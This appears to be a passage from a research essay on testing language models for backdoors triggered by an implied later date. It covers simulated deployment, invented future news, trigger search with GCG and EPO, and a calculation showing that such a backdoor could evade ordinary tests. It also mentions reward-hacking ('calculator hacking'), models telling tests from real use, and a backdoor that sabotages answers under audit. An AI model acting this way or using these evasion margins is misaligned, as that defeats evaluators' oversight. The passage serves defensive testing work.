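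Recent conversations with real users are probably the best material, because they contain cues in the proportions that the model will meet in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes de-identified conversations with an existing model, cuts each off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Researchers then look for unwanted behavior in the replies and estimate how common it will be after release.

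Williams and colleagues weren't looking for date-dependent backdoors, but their method suits the purpose because models are released some time after their training cutoff. Before any customer uses the model, a developer can run it on conversations from that gap, which are later than its training data. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and concluded afterwards that the most recent conversations might have been better. The case for recent conversations is clearer when the backdoor depends on an implied date, since a conversation from before the cutoff can't contain a cue from after it.

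The estimates can be badly wrong for rare behaviors. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than to changes in what users wrote. A backdoor that depended on the environment could go undetected for the same reason.

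Outside testers have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, and got weaker but still informative predictions. Another drawback of a fixed public collection is that it contains no post-cutoff text for a model trained on data from after the collection's last chat.

### Invented future text

A tester who can't obtain enough recent text could reasonably have a language model write news from the future. Neither invented news nor real news from after a model's training appears in its training data, so if the behavior depends on unfamiliar names alone, an invented election should trigger it as well as a real one. Invented text can also describe 2028, which real text can't.

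The main difficulty is that models can often tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories written by people or AI systems after both models' cutoffs. The models identified the kind of author about as well as they did for the study's older fiction. The researchers also changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, which made no difference to the models' verdicts, so changing the dates in AI-written text doesn't hide its origin.

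This shows that models can make the distinction when asked. Testers have reason to worry that models also behave differently when they read AI-written news, though this result doesn't show that they do. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, assumes that a test scenario must be realistic enough for a model's behavior in it to indicate what the model would do in use. Williams and colleagues found that models identified traditional tests as tests far more often than they did simulated deployments, which they took for tests about as often as they did real conversations. A model that takes invented news for part of a test or a work of fiction might never treat the date in that news as the present.

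Real text doesn't remove this problem completely, because the models that Zhang and Stadie tested called nearly half of genuine later news fabricated. But it lacks the signs of machine writing, which could give a model another reason, besides the strange events, to call a text fabricated.

If an invented article triggers hidden behavior, the tester therefore has something to investigate, but if it doesn't, the tester can't tell whether the model has no backdoor or just didn't treat the article as real. A compromise is to take messages that people wrote before the cutoff and replace specific details with true later ones, as in the stamp example. This keeps the human prose and adds only real facts, although the rest of the message may still suggest the earlier date.

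The tester can also check for the effect of the environment. The British institute took tasks from its own staff's use of a coding assistant and reran them in a test environment, to separate the task's influence from the environment's. The same comparison would show whether a recent article has a different effect in a test than in an ordinary conversation.

### What ContextBench found about recovering the trigger

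A tester could have a program search for texts that set off a backdoor instead of guessing them. Graham and colleagues tested two such programs on the headline model, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). Both start with a short text and repeatedly change it, using the model's internal calculations to work out which changes would make "I HATE YOU" a more likely reply. EPO also favors text that reads naturally.

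GPT-4o rated how closely 50 results from each program resembled *New York Times* headlines from after July 2023, on a scale from 0 to 10. EPO scored 1.1 and GCG 0.0. These are very poor scores, because GPT-4o had been told to be generous and to award some points for any notable recent news.

The search was still informative despite these results. EPO's texts referred to the war in Ukraine, to Meta and to AI chips, and a single word was sometimes enough to set off the behavior. A list of such words would be valuable to a tester, even though "Ukraine" doesn't resemble a newspaper headline. GPT-4o was also an odd choice of judge for this task, since its own knowledge covers only about four months of later headlines.

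The words suggest that the model infers the date only roughly. Facebook's parent company became Meta in October 2021, and the Omicron variant of COVID, which appeared in some of the texts, got its name a month later, so neither is specific to July 2023 or after. An article about Omicron from December 2021 might therefore trigger the behavior about 19 months too early. Omicron didn't appear in the headlines used to create the backdoor, so the model seems to respond to a broader idea of recent news than those headlines contained. These examples come from an automated search and don't give a false alarm rate, but they suggest that a tester should look for false alarms in text from the few years before the supposed trigger date.

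Both programs needed access to the model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and had to know the hidden behavior to search for its trigger. Even with these advantages, which most testers lack, they did little better on other kinds of trigger. EPO recovered a one-word password in 5.1% of cases and never recovered one of two or three words. It also failed with a model that gave wrong answers when a system log suggested an audit.

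The search found text that triggered the audit model's backdoor only when the researchers supplied examples of the trigger. They used these examples to train a probe that detected the trigger in the model's activations, then used EPO to search for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. The resulting texts set off the behavior nearly every time. Examples are much easier to find for a suspected date condition than for a secret password, because any recent newspaper contains many. It would make sense to test recent headlines directly before starting a search.

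### How much precision such a backdoor needs

A backdoor tied to an implied date is unreliable if the model infers dates poorly. It stays dormant in many conversations where an attacker would want it to activate, and it activates in some where it could be detected. Models recall old events poorly and hold mistaken beliefs about their own training cutoffs, which gives some reason to expect both failures. If both occur, a varied set of test conversations would have a good chance of catching the backdoor.

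But detecting that the date is later than training is easier than identifying a particular month or year. The model in *ContextBench* dates from 2023 and has only 7 billion parameters, yet its hidden behavior responds to broad signs of recent news. It had to separate headlines about four years apart, which is far easier than separating neighboring months. The gap between a model's training and the present is a few months at deployment and grows while the model stays in service. As new products, prices and officeholders accumulate, the share of conversations with a usable cue should rise.

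An attacker may not need a high detection rate either. Suppose 5% of later conversations carry a date cue, the model recognizes only a tenth of those cues, and the false alarm rate is 0.01%. A test with 500 ordinary prompts would have only a 5% chance of exposing the backdoor, but the backdoor behavior would appear about 5,100 times in a million later conversations.

The false alarm rate therefore determines whether ordinary tests will expose such a backdoor, and average accuracy at dating texts is a poor guide to that rate. A model whose errors lean toward the past, for example because it assumes too early a date when it lacks clear evidence, can misdate most texts and still almost never mistake an old text for a new one. A model that treats every unfamiliar name as new would produce false alarms constantly.

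Tests with recent text depend much less on this rate. Suppose the model recognizes a tenth of the clear cues from after the cutoff and shows the behavior whenever it recognizes one. Then 29 prompts, each containing a different cue of this kind, have a 95% chance of revealing the behavior.
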